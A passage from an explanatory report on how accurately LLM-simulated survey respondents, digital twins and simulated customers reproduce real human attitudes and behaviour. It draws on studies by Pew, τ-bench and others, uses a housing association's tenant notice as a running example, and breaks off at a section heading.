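Li and Ji looked for the cause by rewriting some of the interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive arguments. Predictions about attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but predictions about action moved up or down with no clear pattern. They also told the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes, but this didn't reliably help. It reduced the error on action by about 2 points for the message about scientific consensus, and increased it by about 8 points for one that asked people to imagine their future selves.

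Linking opinion and action too closely can't fully explain the models' errors, because the reasoning prompt produced the closest link and still gave the smallest overall error on treatment effects. Li and Ji think the models also fail to capture how a particular intervention leads people to act. The models did better with messages about social norms, which people often put into writing, than with exercises that depend on personal experience. Similarly, a model can read in a notice that tenants must enter a code from a text message, but the notice doesn't mention that one of the buildings has terrible signal.

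The same problem appears in research on misinformation. *Overstating attitudes ignoring networks LLM biases in simulating misinformation susceptibility* (Choi and Youn, 2026) compared simulated answers with human surveys. The simulations consistently overstated the link between believing a claim and sharing it, and made little use of people's personal networks. For example, a tenant may forward a complaint she doesn't quite believe because her sister runs the residents' group. A simulation based only on her opinions would probably fail to predict this.

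### What personas add to a prediction

In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) asked 1,511 adults in Serbia how they would react to 56 social media posts, then tested whether 27 models playing the same people could predict their reactions. The models matched 70.7% of the reactions. Always predicting the most common response would score higher, about 79.3%, because people rarely chose some reactions, such as sharing, according to Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*.

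In a second study, Bojić and colleagues had the models predict only whether each person would like or dislike a post. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for any rule that ignores the post and the person, and 1 for perfect prediction. The models scored 0.29, clearly better than chance, but a simple classifier that learned from human reactions which words go with likes and dislikes scored 0.36.

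Unlike the persona agents, the classifier has to be trained on human reactions. An agent that sends thousands of payment reminders will soon have enough data to train one, and should check whether its simulated customers predict reactions any better than the classifier does. The housing association has no such data, so a simulation might still help it. The Serbian participants only said how they would react, and may behave differently in their own feeds.

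Digital twins did better against simple methods in a study of messages that encourage people to quit smoking. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used 3,010 ratings from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30, who each rated ten messages on five-point scales. The twins received each person's profile and seven of their ratings, then predicted the other three.

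The best twins predicted the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the question. Models without the person's earlier ratings reached at most 39%, and the conventional statistical methods 38%. When the researchers reduced the scale to negative, neutral and positive, the best twins were right 66% to 75% of the time.

The conventional methods had a harder task than the Serbian classifier because they used only facts about the smoker, such as age and cigarettes smoked per day, and not the text of the message. They also didn't use the person's earlier ratings. Some people rate nearly everything "very good", so a method that repeated each person's usual rating might have done quite well. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how well the twins can predict which message suits whom.

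The study also measured how helpful smokers thought the messages were, not whether anyone quit. Han and colleagues cite evidence that such ratings are associated with later changes in behaviour. But opinions and actions were only loosely connected in the climate experiment, so an agent shouldn't assume the best-rated message will help the most people stop smoking.

### Testing a forecast by hiding the intervention

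A model can predict results fairly well without paying attention to the intervention. If tenants usually ignore letters in December, it can correctly forecast a weak response to a December letter without reading a word of it. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, presents a way to detect this in forecasts of clinical trials. A system predicts the difference between two groups of patients twice, once with full information and once with everything that identifies the treatment removed. Koyun calls the improvement *interventional skill*:

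interventional skill = 1 − (error with the treatment shown / error with it hidden)

Each error is the average squared difference between the predicted and real effects. A score of 0 means knowing the treatment didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse.

Koyun tested this on 878 comparisons from 655 trials that reported results in 2023 or later. The first two columns below show how much of the error each system removed compared with predicting the same average effect for every trial.

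| System | Treatment hidden | Treatment shown | Interventional skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program trained on past trials | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |

The program trained on past trials did better without information about the treatment, although every system looks useful when given it. Claude Sonnet 5 got most of its accuracy from other details, such as the disease and the kind of comparison group, but including the treatment clearly helped. The smaller models' scores were too close to zero to be sure of any benefit.

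These scores probably understate the models' knowledge of treatments, because other details often reveal the treatment. A language model identified the class of the hidden drug 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Memorized trial results could also inflate the scores. Koyun could rule out memorization only for 217 comparisons from trials that finished after Llama's training data ended. Llama's skill on those was 0.01, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether memorization explained its earlier score.

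Drugs work through the body as well as through people's reactions, so the scores don't apply to letters, but the same method can be used. Suppose the association has records of 40 old notices and the response to each. The agent predicts each response twice, first from the topic, the date and the tenants, and then with the text of the notice as well. If adding the text lowers the squared error from 100 to 80, the skill is 1 − 80/100 = 0.20. If the error rises to 110, the agent predicts better without the text and shouldn't be used to choose between drafts.

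Koyun also swapped the two groups in the description, and Claude Sonnet 5's prediction changed sign, as it should, in 86% of comparisons. An agent can run a similar check without any human data. If it predicts that Notice C will beat Notice A by 4 points, it should predict the same winner when it sees the notices in the opposite order. If the predicted winner changes, the agent has good reason to ignore the forecast, though a forecast that passes the check can still be wrong.

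### Which tests would settle the question

Running the same current models on both the *Nature* archive and the climate data would be a useful experiment. GPT-4 is now old, and Li and Ji used lightweight models, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models. If a stronger model predicted the climate effects much more accurately, Li and Ji's finding would mostly be a warning about small models. If its answers were more realistic but its predicted effects were still wrong, the problem would be much harder to dismiss. Models trained on past experiments, like those of Kolluri, Wu and colleagues in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, should be tested the same way.

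Testing whether models can predict real behaviour would require a different experiment. Several organisations could each write a few similar messages, record the models' forecasts, and then send the messages to random groups of people. They would count payments, registrations or cancellations, and compare the models' forecasts with those of staff and of a classifier trained on earlier messages. The messages would have to be new, so that no model could have seen the results in training. To test whether personas help, the organisations could also ask the same model to role-play recipients and, separately, to forecast the result directly.

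A model's score should reflect how much its choice of message improves the outcome. Suppose four payment reminders would get 50%, 51%, 52% and 55% of customers to pay, an average of 52%. A model that picks the third reminder has found the second-best one but does no better than the average random choice. Picking the fourth gains 3 percentage points over that average, or 150 more payments for every 5,000 reminders.

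It may get harder to keep such tests free of contamination. Josef Brüderl of LMU Munich, quoted by taz, worries about a degenerative process in which results based on synthetic data feed into the next generation of synthetic data. A future model could then appear to predict an experiment correctly because its training data included another model's prediction of the result. Researchers therefore need to label simulated results clearly and test new models against results from people.

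## Do simulated crowds vary as much as real ones?

A simulation can get the tenants' average reaction right and still miss nearly everyone who will complain. Suppose the 2,000 tenants rate online booking 6 out of 10 on average, their scores follow a bell curve, and anyone who gives it less than 2 complains. The number of complaints then depends heavily on the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average.

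| Average approval | Standard deviation | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 46 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 12 |

With a standard deviation of 2, a score of 2 is two standard deviations below the average. About 2.3% of a bell curve lies below that point, or 46 tenants. If the simulated scores have a standard deviation of 1, the same score is four standard deviations below the average and the expected number of complaints is 0.06, so the association would plan for none. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and a cluster of furious tenants would make the gap even larger.

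### Pew's test with digital twins

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published a comparison of people's survey answers with those of their digital twins. The people belonged to its American Trends Panel, which is nationally representative of US adults, and had answered surveys in January, March or April 2026. The researchers built 6,700 twins for the January survey, 3,398 for the March survey and 4,981 for the April survey.

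The unusually detailed profiles included income, religious attendance, internet use and past votes, along with 71 further items from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. GPT-5.1, acting as a social scientist, also wrote a short commentary on each person. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered as each twin, one question at a time, with the twin's earlier answers in the prompt.

On average, the twins' results were 12.4 percentage points away from the human ones. The errors that Pew Research Center reports for particular groups were mostly larger:

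| Group | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| College graduates | 11.9 |
| Adults with no college education | 13.6 |
| Democrats and Democratic leaners | 13.6 |
| Hispanic adults | 13.9 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
| Republicans and Republican leaners | 16.1 |

The twins also did especially badly for people who rarely or never use the internet. That is a problem for the housing association, whose main worry is the 160 tenants who aren't online.

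Many of the twins' answers were close to unanimous. Asked whether the United States or China benefits more from their trade, 98% of twins chose China, compared with 42% of people. All the twins thought China had been getting stronger, but only 62% of people did. Pew Research Center found that 47% of questions had at least one answer option that no twin chose, whereas every option was chosen by someone in the human surveys. Unusual lives were also missing from the simulated surveys. About 7% of Americans sleep four hours or less or ten hours or more, but no twin did.

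The twins were also rarely unsure. According to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), people chose "not sure" 16% of the time on opinion questions that offered it, while the twins chose it 4% of the time, even though the prompt said it was realistic not to know things. Undecided tenants are probably the ones a better notice could win over, so a simulation without them is a poor way to compare notices.

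The twins' opinions also stayed the same when the public's changed. In January 2026, 37% of Americans approved of President Trump's performance, and in April 34% did. The twins' figure was 46% both times. They were close to the truth for Democrats, but in April 88% of Republican twins approved, compared with 69% of real Republicans. Pew Research Center found the same average error, 12 points, on the more than 120 questions that had appeared in earlier surveys. An agent could describe recent events in the prompt, such as two crashes of the booking website, but it would have to know which events mattered to people.

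### Two models, two different publics

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 answer the January survey. Its average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus, but the two models were wrong in different ways. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) gives these figures for people who voted for Trump in 2024:

| View of Trump's performance | Voters | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
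|---|---|---|---|
| Approve very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| Approve not so strongly | 19% | 53% | 9% |

Throughout the survey, Opus tended to choose the middle of a scale and GPT-5.1 the ends. An agent using Opus would probably expect too few complaints from the tenants, while one using GPT-5.1 might expect too many.

Averaging the two models' estimates helps only when one is too high and the other too low. The average for very strong approval is 67%, almost exactly right. But both models overestimated total approval, so their average of 98% is also above the true figure of 84%.

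In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (2024), Bisbee et al. had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo play people with various demographic and political characteristics and rate their feelings about social and political groups. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that the answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt and the date.

### Lost spread and caricature

A simulated crowd can be too uniform in several ways, and a method that fixes one may leave the others untouched.

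Underdispersion means that the answers bunch together. In the Pew surveys, 77% of Democratic twins had an unfavourable view of Israel, close to the 81% of real Democrats who did. But only 9% of the twins had a *very* unfavourable view, compared with 44% of real Democrats. The simulation got the direction of opinion right but missed most of its intensity, which is what makes a tenant who dislikes a change complain about it.

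Caricature exaggerates the differences between groups and shrinks the differences within them. Among Hispanic adults, 42% said they were likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 97% of their simulated twins. For everyone else, the figures were 25% and 22%. The gap between the two groups was therefore 17 points among real people and 75 points among the twins. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, cite earlier studies that also found that simulated samples flatten or caricature groups, including Cheng and colleagues (2023) and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025).

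A simulation can caricature groups by exaggerating the differences between them and still get the overall spread exactly right. Suppose half of the 2,000 tenants are over 65, and 40% of them register, compared with 80% of the younger ones. A simulation that predicts 20% and 100% gets the total of 1,200 registrations right, and so the overall split between registering and not registering. But an agent that relied on it would offer help only to older tenants, and the 200 younger ones who needed help would get none.

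### Answers that follow too closely from the persona

Real people are often hard to predict from their age, job and values alone. *Answering the persona, not the person* tests whether simulated people are too. It uses 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received 31 facts about each person, including 21 personal values, and answered 15 questions as that person on topics such as trust, immigration and climate change.

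The study then measures how much of the variation in answers a statistical formula can predict from the 31 facts. All figures are percentages of the variation (variance) in the human answers, averaged over the 15 questions.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the persona | 19.2 | 61.7 | 46.8 |
| Not predictable | 80.8 | 25.5 | 14.7 |
| Total | 100 | 87.2 | 61.5 |

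The bottom row shows underdispersion. GPT-5-mini's answers had 61.5% of the human variance, so their standard deviation was about 78% of the human one. If its simulated tenants varied too little by the same proportion, their standard deviation would be 1.57 instead of 2, and there would be 11 complaints instead of 46.

The top row shows a separate fault, which the study calls *over-determination*, where the persona determines the simulated answer far more than it determines the real one. This can happen even when simulated answers vary as much as real ones. Both models' answers on whether children should learn obedience varied more than people's did, and the variation explained by the persona alone was larger than the total variation in people's answers.

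The averages were off as well, typically by about half a human standard deviation. The simulated Europeans were more interested in politics and more worried about climate change than the real ones. If a model also made the tenants half a standard deviation too positive, their average would be 7, and GPT-5-mini's 11 complaints would drop to 1.

### People who agree with themselves too much

Bang and colleagues examined how people's answers to different questions are related. Most people don't have a consistent ideology. For example, someone can support strict climate rules and still want lower taxes. The researchers gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of people in three US surveys, and compared the models' answers with the real ones.

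Simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real ones, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of their variation. The strongest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, had the highest figure for both, but it answered all of a persona's questions in a single request, which may have encouraged consistency. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Answering the persona, not the person* put every question in a separate request and still found that simulated answers differed along only about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for human answers.

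This matters when the association asks about more than one thing. Suppose 10% of tenants dislike the website and 10% distrust the repair contractor. If the two opinions are unrelated, 19% of tenants (380 people) have at least one complaint, and 20 of them have both. If the same tenants always hold both opinions, only 200 people have a complaint, and all of them have both. An over-consistent simulation pushes the forecast towards the second case, so it predicts too few tenants with any complaint and too many with both.

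### Where the uniformity comes from

A model asked to play a tenant may be giving its best guess about her, and best guesses about 2,000 people vary much less than the people themselves do.

The European results fit this explanation. For each profile, the study estimated the average answer that real people with that profile would give. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with this average and GPT-5-mini's had 0.55, compared with 0.44 for real people's own answers. The models' correlations with the answers of the particular person behind each profile were lower, at 0.28 and 0.26. The study describes a pattern in the answers but doesn't establish what happens inside the models.

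It also suggests that the models guess by relying heavily on whichever fact in the persona is closest in meaning to the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, the value people placed on equal treatment made up 67% of what was predictable in GPT-5-mini's answers. It made up only 14% for real people, whose country mattered more than that value did. So if a persona says a tenant "likes to be independent", that one fact might almost determine her simulated reaction to online booking.

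Another candidate is the "correct answer" effect, described in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024). The researchers discovered it by accident when they gave 14 psychology studies to GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. They couldn't analyse six of the studies as planned because GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to a central question in nearly every run. It chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 in all 520 runs, while people split roughly evenly. It also always said it was not permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, even when the researchers gave it a random age, race, religion and education each time.

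Some of these answers depended only on the order of the options. GPT-3.5 described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs, and as strongly liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the list. Six of the nine uniform answers they tested stayed the same when the order was reversed. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but the twins' answers on trade with China, at 98%, look similarly uniform.

The experiments show the effect but not its cause. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu suggest that the training data, later fine-tuning or a filter OpenAI applied could be responsible, but they tested none of these. Post-training is a plausible cause. Developers typically ask people which of two replies they prefer and adjust the model towards the preferred ones, so if people tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, the model will learn to give typical replies. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a 2024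 study by Kirk and colleagues in which training on human preferences made a model's output less diverse than it was after an earlier stage of fine-tuning. It is still conjecture that this explains the missing variety in survey answers, or that caricature comes from stereotypes in online text, though Pew's researchers consider the second explanation likely.

### Adding detail to the personas

If personas based on only a few facts produce stereotypes, more detailed ones should produce more individual answers. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Europeans over 50, using questions about retirement and money. One set of simulated people was based on seven facts about each real person, such as age, country and income. The other set also used the person's answers to about 175 survey questions.

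The detailed personas' answers came closer to the human spread, while the simple ones' answers tended towards the average. Only the detailed personas reproduced an earlier finding about how knowledge, attitude to risk and thinking about the future combine to affect saving. But they gave too few extreme answers and got too many factual questions right. Several of the researchers work for the insurer AXA.

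Pew's twins, however, lost much of the spread despite having very detailed profiles. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns gave GPT-5 information about people's voting records and attitudes, which did not reliably improve accuracy. Their report comes from Verasight, a polling firm with an interest in surveys of real people. The firm later built the strongest simulation it could and concluded, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, that the simulation recovers partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but fails on almost everything else.

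Extra detail probably helps most when it is relevant to the question, as answers about health and money are to a question about retirement. For the association, knowing how a tenant paid her last three bills is likely more useful than knowing her life story.

### Adding randomness

The cheapest way to get more varied answers is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. It raises the probability of each option to the power of 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives every tenant a 90% chance of accepting the notice and a 10% chance of refusing. At a temperature of 2, the chances become 75% and 25%:

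- √0.9 / (√0.9 + √0.1) = 0.75
- √0.1 / (√0.9 + √0.1) = 0.25

The forecast rises from 200 refusals to 500, but different tenants refuse each time the agent runs the simulation. Real people were steadier in one of the surveys that Bang and colleagues used. They answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. With Qwen, an open model, the researchers tried higher temperatures, detailed backstories and instructions to hold mixed views, and the simulated people switched sides in about 15% to 18% of cases. An association that surveyed these simulated people before and after a notice would see changes of opinion that the notice hadn't caused.

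Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reproduce the missing variation between people either. *Answering the persona, not the person* asked GPT-5-mini each question three times, and the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that personas fail to predict.

Bang and colleagues therefore gave the personas lasting differences by assigning each one a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and some issues on which it is more liberal or more conservative than others with similar politics. Personas with little interest in politics got more of these exceptions, as research on voters would suggest. The researchers then made each persona's answers more consistent and adjusted the totals to match published survey results for each party.

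On Qwen and a second open model, the new personas reproduced the real correlations better than six other kinds of persona did, when all the personas answered about as consistently as people do. Results on GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed. The new personas also still reacted too strongly to messages. News stories shifted real people's opinions by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for standard personas on Qwen and 0.39 to 0.48 for the new personas.

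The exceptions are random, so the method can make a crowd more realistic, but it can't show which tenants will object. It also needs survey results to adjust the totals, and the researchers have so far tested it only on American political questions.

### Asking for the answer in another form

An agent can ask a model directly for percentages instead of adding up 2,000 best guesses. Meister and colleagues (2025), cited by Bang and colleagues, found that models describe a group's spread of answers better than they simulate it, and the results from BehaviorBench agree. Pew Research Center acknowledges that direct estimates are generally more accurate, but it used twins to see where simulated people go wrong. Opus 4.6 could therefore probably do better than the 12-point error Pew found.

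*Verbalized sampling* applies the same idea to a single person. The agent prompts the model for several possible reactions with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. For one tenant, the model might output "registers, 60%; phones, 25%; does nothing, 15%". Role-play could return "registers" every time, but with this method she does nothing in about 15 of every 100 draws. The method relies on the probabilities being right, and it can never produce a reaction that isn't on the list.

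The agent can also let simulated people answer in their own words and convert each reply into a score afterwards, which keeps them from always choosing the same number. PyMC Labs developed such a method with Colgate-Palmolive. Software compares each reply with a reference statement for every point on the scale, then divides the score among the points whose statements the reply most resembles. "I might try it if it were cheaper" would be split mostly between "unlikely to buy" and "neutral".

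According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, Maier and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. It ranked the products by purchase intent about 90% as reliably as a repeat of the human survey would. The spread of its answers was also similar to that of the human answers, with a similarity score above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

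That score is a poor measure of how well a simulation predicts complaints. It is usually 1 minus the largest difference, at any point on the scale, between the share of real people at or below that point and the share of simulated people. Suppose a simulation gets the tenants' average approval right but has a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 2. The largest difference is about 12 percentage points, so the similarity is 0.88, which is above 0.85. But the simulation predicts one complaint when there are actually 46.

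An agent that needs to predict complaints should therefore test its simulation on past complaints. If the association knows that 50 of its tenants complained about last year's change to rubbish collection, it can simulate that change and count the simulated complaints. If there are only three, the association should base its estimates on its own records instead.

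## Are simulated people too agreeable and too rational?

A tenant who gets a letter from her landlord may leave it unopened for a week, skim it, get the date wrong and blame the landlord. A model playing that tenant reads every word, understands it and replies politely. The most obvious possible cause is post-training, which teaches models to be helpful, courteous and correct. They may keep those habits when playing someone who is none of these things.

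Researchers have directly measured how overly polite simulated people are in customer service. Whether simulated people are too rational depends more on the model and the task. The evidence that post-training causes either fault is circumstantial.

### Real and simulated customers on the same tasks

The most useful comparisons come from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline or an online shop, normally played by a language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the US play the customers on 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 models. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

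If a repairs chatbot showed the same gap, the housing association would expect 222 failures in every 1,000 conversations and get 364.

The messages suggest why simulated customers are easier to serve:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

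In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human player answered the agent's questions with fragments, such as a bare name and postcode, and took eight turns. GPT-4o took three turns, writing in full sentences, confirming the refund and thanking the agent. In another task, the conversation got stuck on the wrong flight reservation. The human player became terse and kept repeating that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to go ahead with part of the request.

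Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and survey ratings into a score out of 100 for similarity to people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Some models came closer on particular measures. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 for its reactions when things went wrong, while people scored 93.5.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller gap in success on 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with people in the US and 50.0% with simulated customers. The 50.0% partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks, because they took three from each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%. The difference in tone was clearer, with polite phrases in 39.2% of simulated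 customers' messages and 19.9% of people's.

Conversations with human and simulated customers also failed for different reasons. Among the 45 failures the researchers examined from each group, human customers caused 28 and simulated customers caused 18. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would pay too little attention to customers who misunderstand the agent or do only part of what it needs.

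Simulated customers also represented some groups better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly its success rate with simulated customers. With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded only 39.4% of the time, and 33.4% with those in this group aged 55 or over.

Both studies may understate how much simulated customers differ from real ones. The human participants were playing a role and had no refund at stake, so the results can't show how often real customers give up. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 screen the human conversations and dropped those that failed, partly for lack of reasonable effort. This probably removed some of the least cooperative people.

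### Generous ratings

Simulated people also tend to rate things too highly. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked people and models the same questions about the agent. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's range, and its overall performance by 18%. It also overstated people's willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

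Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues found something similar with older models in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (2024). GPT-4's ratings of when a robot should apologise, explain itself or ask for help correlated closely with people's (0.82 on average). But the models gave higher ratings than people did, especially to a robot that simply says what is happening or what it will do next. The association's notice does much the same, so simulated tenants may overstate how much real tenants like being told.

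### Knowing too much

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) tested how models simulate people with various surnames answering general-knowledge questions. Real people's guesses vary widely, but most of the people simulated by the newest models tested, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave exactly the right answer, even for the melting point of aluminium (660°C). The researchers called this *hyper-accuracy distortion*. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to drive to the moon. In the story, she divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and correctly gets about 3,982 hours.

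Those models are now old, but in 2026 Pew's digital twins were still unsure less often than real people. A simulated tenant may likewise know what a tenancy reference number is and where to find it, and easily fill in a form that some real tenants can't complete.

### Choosing too well

A 50% chance of £100 has an *expected value* of £50, the average payout over many tries. Someone who cares only about expected value will prefer this gamble to a certain £45, but many people would take the £45.

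*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models such as GPT-4o with a large dataset of human decisions. The models simulated people making the choices and, separately, predicted what people would choose. In both cases, the models' answers were closer to expected value theory than people's choices were. Anthis and colleagues suggest asking for predictions as a remedy for excess agreeableness, but doing so here didn't remove the excess rationality.

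Much of the later work tests how models choose when they aren't playing a person. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), GPT-4o valued nearly all gambles at or close to their expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also maximise expected gains by default. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a four-parameter formula predicted reasoning models' choices almost perfectly, but worked less well for ordinary chat models.

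Other results suggest that models aren't perfectly rational. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* also found that most models resemble people in their attitude to risk and how they weigh probabilities. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that every model it tested distorted probabilities more than people did, although two chose much more consistently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that more advanced models are more human-like on tasks about preferences, while the most advanced often give rational answers on tasks about beliefs.

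Models can also reproduce some well-known irrational behaviour. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so someone who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. People usually reject very low offers, and Aher and colleagues found that people simulated by their largest model did too. However, the game is famous, and its results were almost certainly in the training data.

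The tenants' simulation may leave out procrastination. Registering takes ten minutes and could save an hour on hold later, so a sensible simulated tenant registers tonight, while a real tenant can agree with the whole notice and still not get round to it.

### Simulated people who are harsher than real ones

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* compares simulated people with the results of 15 human studies. The twelve models tested scored between 50 and 64 out of 100 on average, and some of their simulated people were far too suspicious. One test measures whether people give more truthful information when a website links to its privacy policy. Simulated people whose personas described their general attitude to privacy gave false details in at least 99 of 100 cases, with or without the link.

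Other personas, which included beliefs related to the topic of the test, made the simulated people implausibly conscientious. When asked whether they shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away, 754 of 759 gave the highest answer, and only one mentioned not having the equipment. When the personas described only a general attitude to security and privacy, 461 gave the highest answer and 125 mentioned practical obstacles, such as not owning a shredder. The simulated people seem to treat a trait as a rule without exceptions, which can make them too trusting or too hostile.

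The benchmark's scores for behaviour are hard to interpret. A simulation that shows no difference between a casual website and a formal one scores 50. If 70% of simulated people disclose something on the casual site and 50% do on the formal one, the ratio is 1.4 and the score is about 54. The published formula keeps raising the score until the ratio reaches 100, whatever the ratio was among real people. A score of 95 requires a ratio of about 63, so a very high score may mean that the simulation exaggerates the effect.

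Simulated customers can also be harder to serve than real ones. In tests by Seshadri and colleagues, a GPT-4o agent succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five attempts with simulated customers. But the researchers picked those tasks because of the five failures, and the agent would probably have done better on some of them in a sixth attempt with simulated customers.

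### Is post-training to blame?

Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training caused hyper-accuracy because earlier GPT models didn't show it. But those models also differed in other ways, such as size. A better test would simulate the same people with the same model before and after post-training.

Such a test is difficult because a model straight out of pretraining doesn't reliably follow instructions. Wachowiak and colleagues included a GPT-3 model without post-training, and it gave every scenario the same score. Because it couldn't do the task, its scores aren't evidence that it was less polite. A fairer comparison would give models with and without post-training the start of a customer's conversation to continue, then count how often the customer says thank you, swears or leaves.

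At least two other causes could produce the same faults. One is that typing is tedious for people but not for models, which is partly why people write messages as short as "wrong reservation". The other is pretraining. Liu and colleagues point out that people also tend to assume others are rational when interpreting their behaviour, and that models' inferences about people's choices correlate strongly with human inferences. A model could therefore have learned from what people write about one another to treat human decisions as more rational than they are.

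It's also unclear whether more capable models simulate people better. In the τ-bench comparison, more capable GPT models generally simulated customers better, while other model families showed no reliable improvement. In the security and privacy benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini scored ten points higher than the larger GPT-4.1, and extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5. The researchers think capable models may be worse at imitating careless decisions, but they didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant.

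Whatever the cause, softened answers are harder to detect than refusals, which the agent can count. If the model writes a mildly disappointed reply where a real person would be abusive, the results still look complete.

### Asking for rudeness

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to be more difficult. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

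| Share of the customer's messages | People | Usual prompt | Prompt for realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a polite phrase | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Express emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Suggest a different approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The simulated customers became less polite, but they also became too unsure of themselves and expressed less frustration. Their overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment was small, and the researchers counted emotion by matching words, which can miss sarcasm.

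When simulated frustration does appear, it can be theatrical. A human customer who wanted to exchange some luggage but had no order number apologised and asked if that was all right. The same customer, played by GPT-4o, wondered if they were cursed and begged for the next email address to work. In an example from *Sparks of Rationality*, a model deliberately performs fear. It concludes that it should gamble, then decides against it "since the user wants me to show fear".

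Seshadri and colleagues tried a narrower instruction, telling the simulated customer to use at most one or two polite phrases in the whole conversation. The agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, closer to the 45.2% with US participants. Across levels of difficulty, the simulation then matched Indian, Kenyan and African American Vernacular English speakers better, but Nigerian and Standard American English speakers slightly worse, so one level of politeness won't suit every group of tenants.

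Asking models to reason imperfectly has similar limits. In the security and privacy benchmark, researchers told models to weigh convenience, effort, trust and risk as people do in everyday life. On one test, explanations that mentioned a "benefit" rose from 13 to 61 out of 100, but the number of simulated people who kept sensitive information to themselves rose only from 79 to 90. Across four models, the instruction raised behaviour scores by about three points but lowered attitude scores by about two. Real people often claim to be very careful about security and then act otherwise, but the instruction also made the simulated people's claims more modest.

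### Ignoring the notice, misreading it and calling a newspaper

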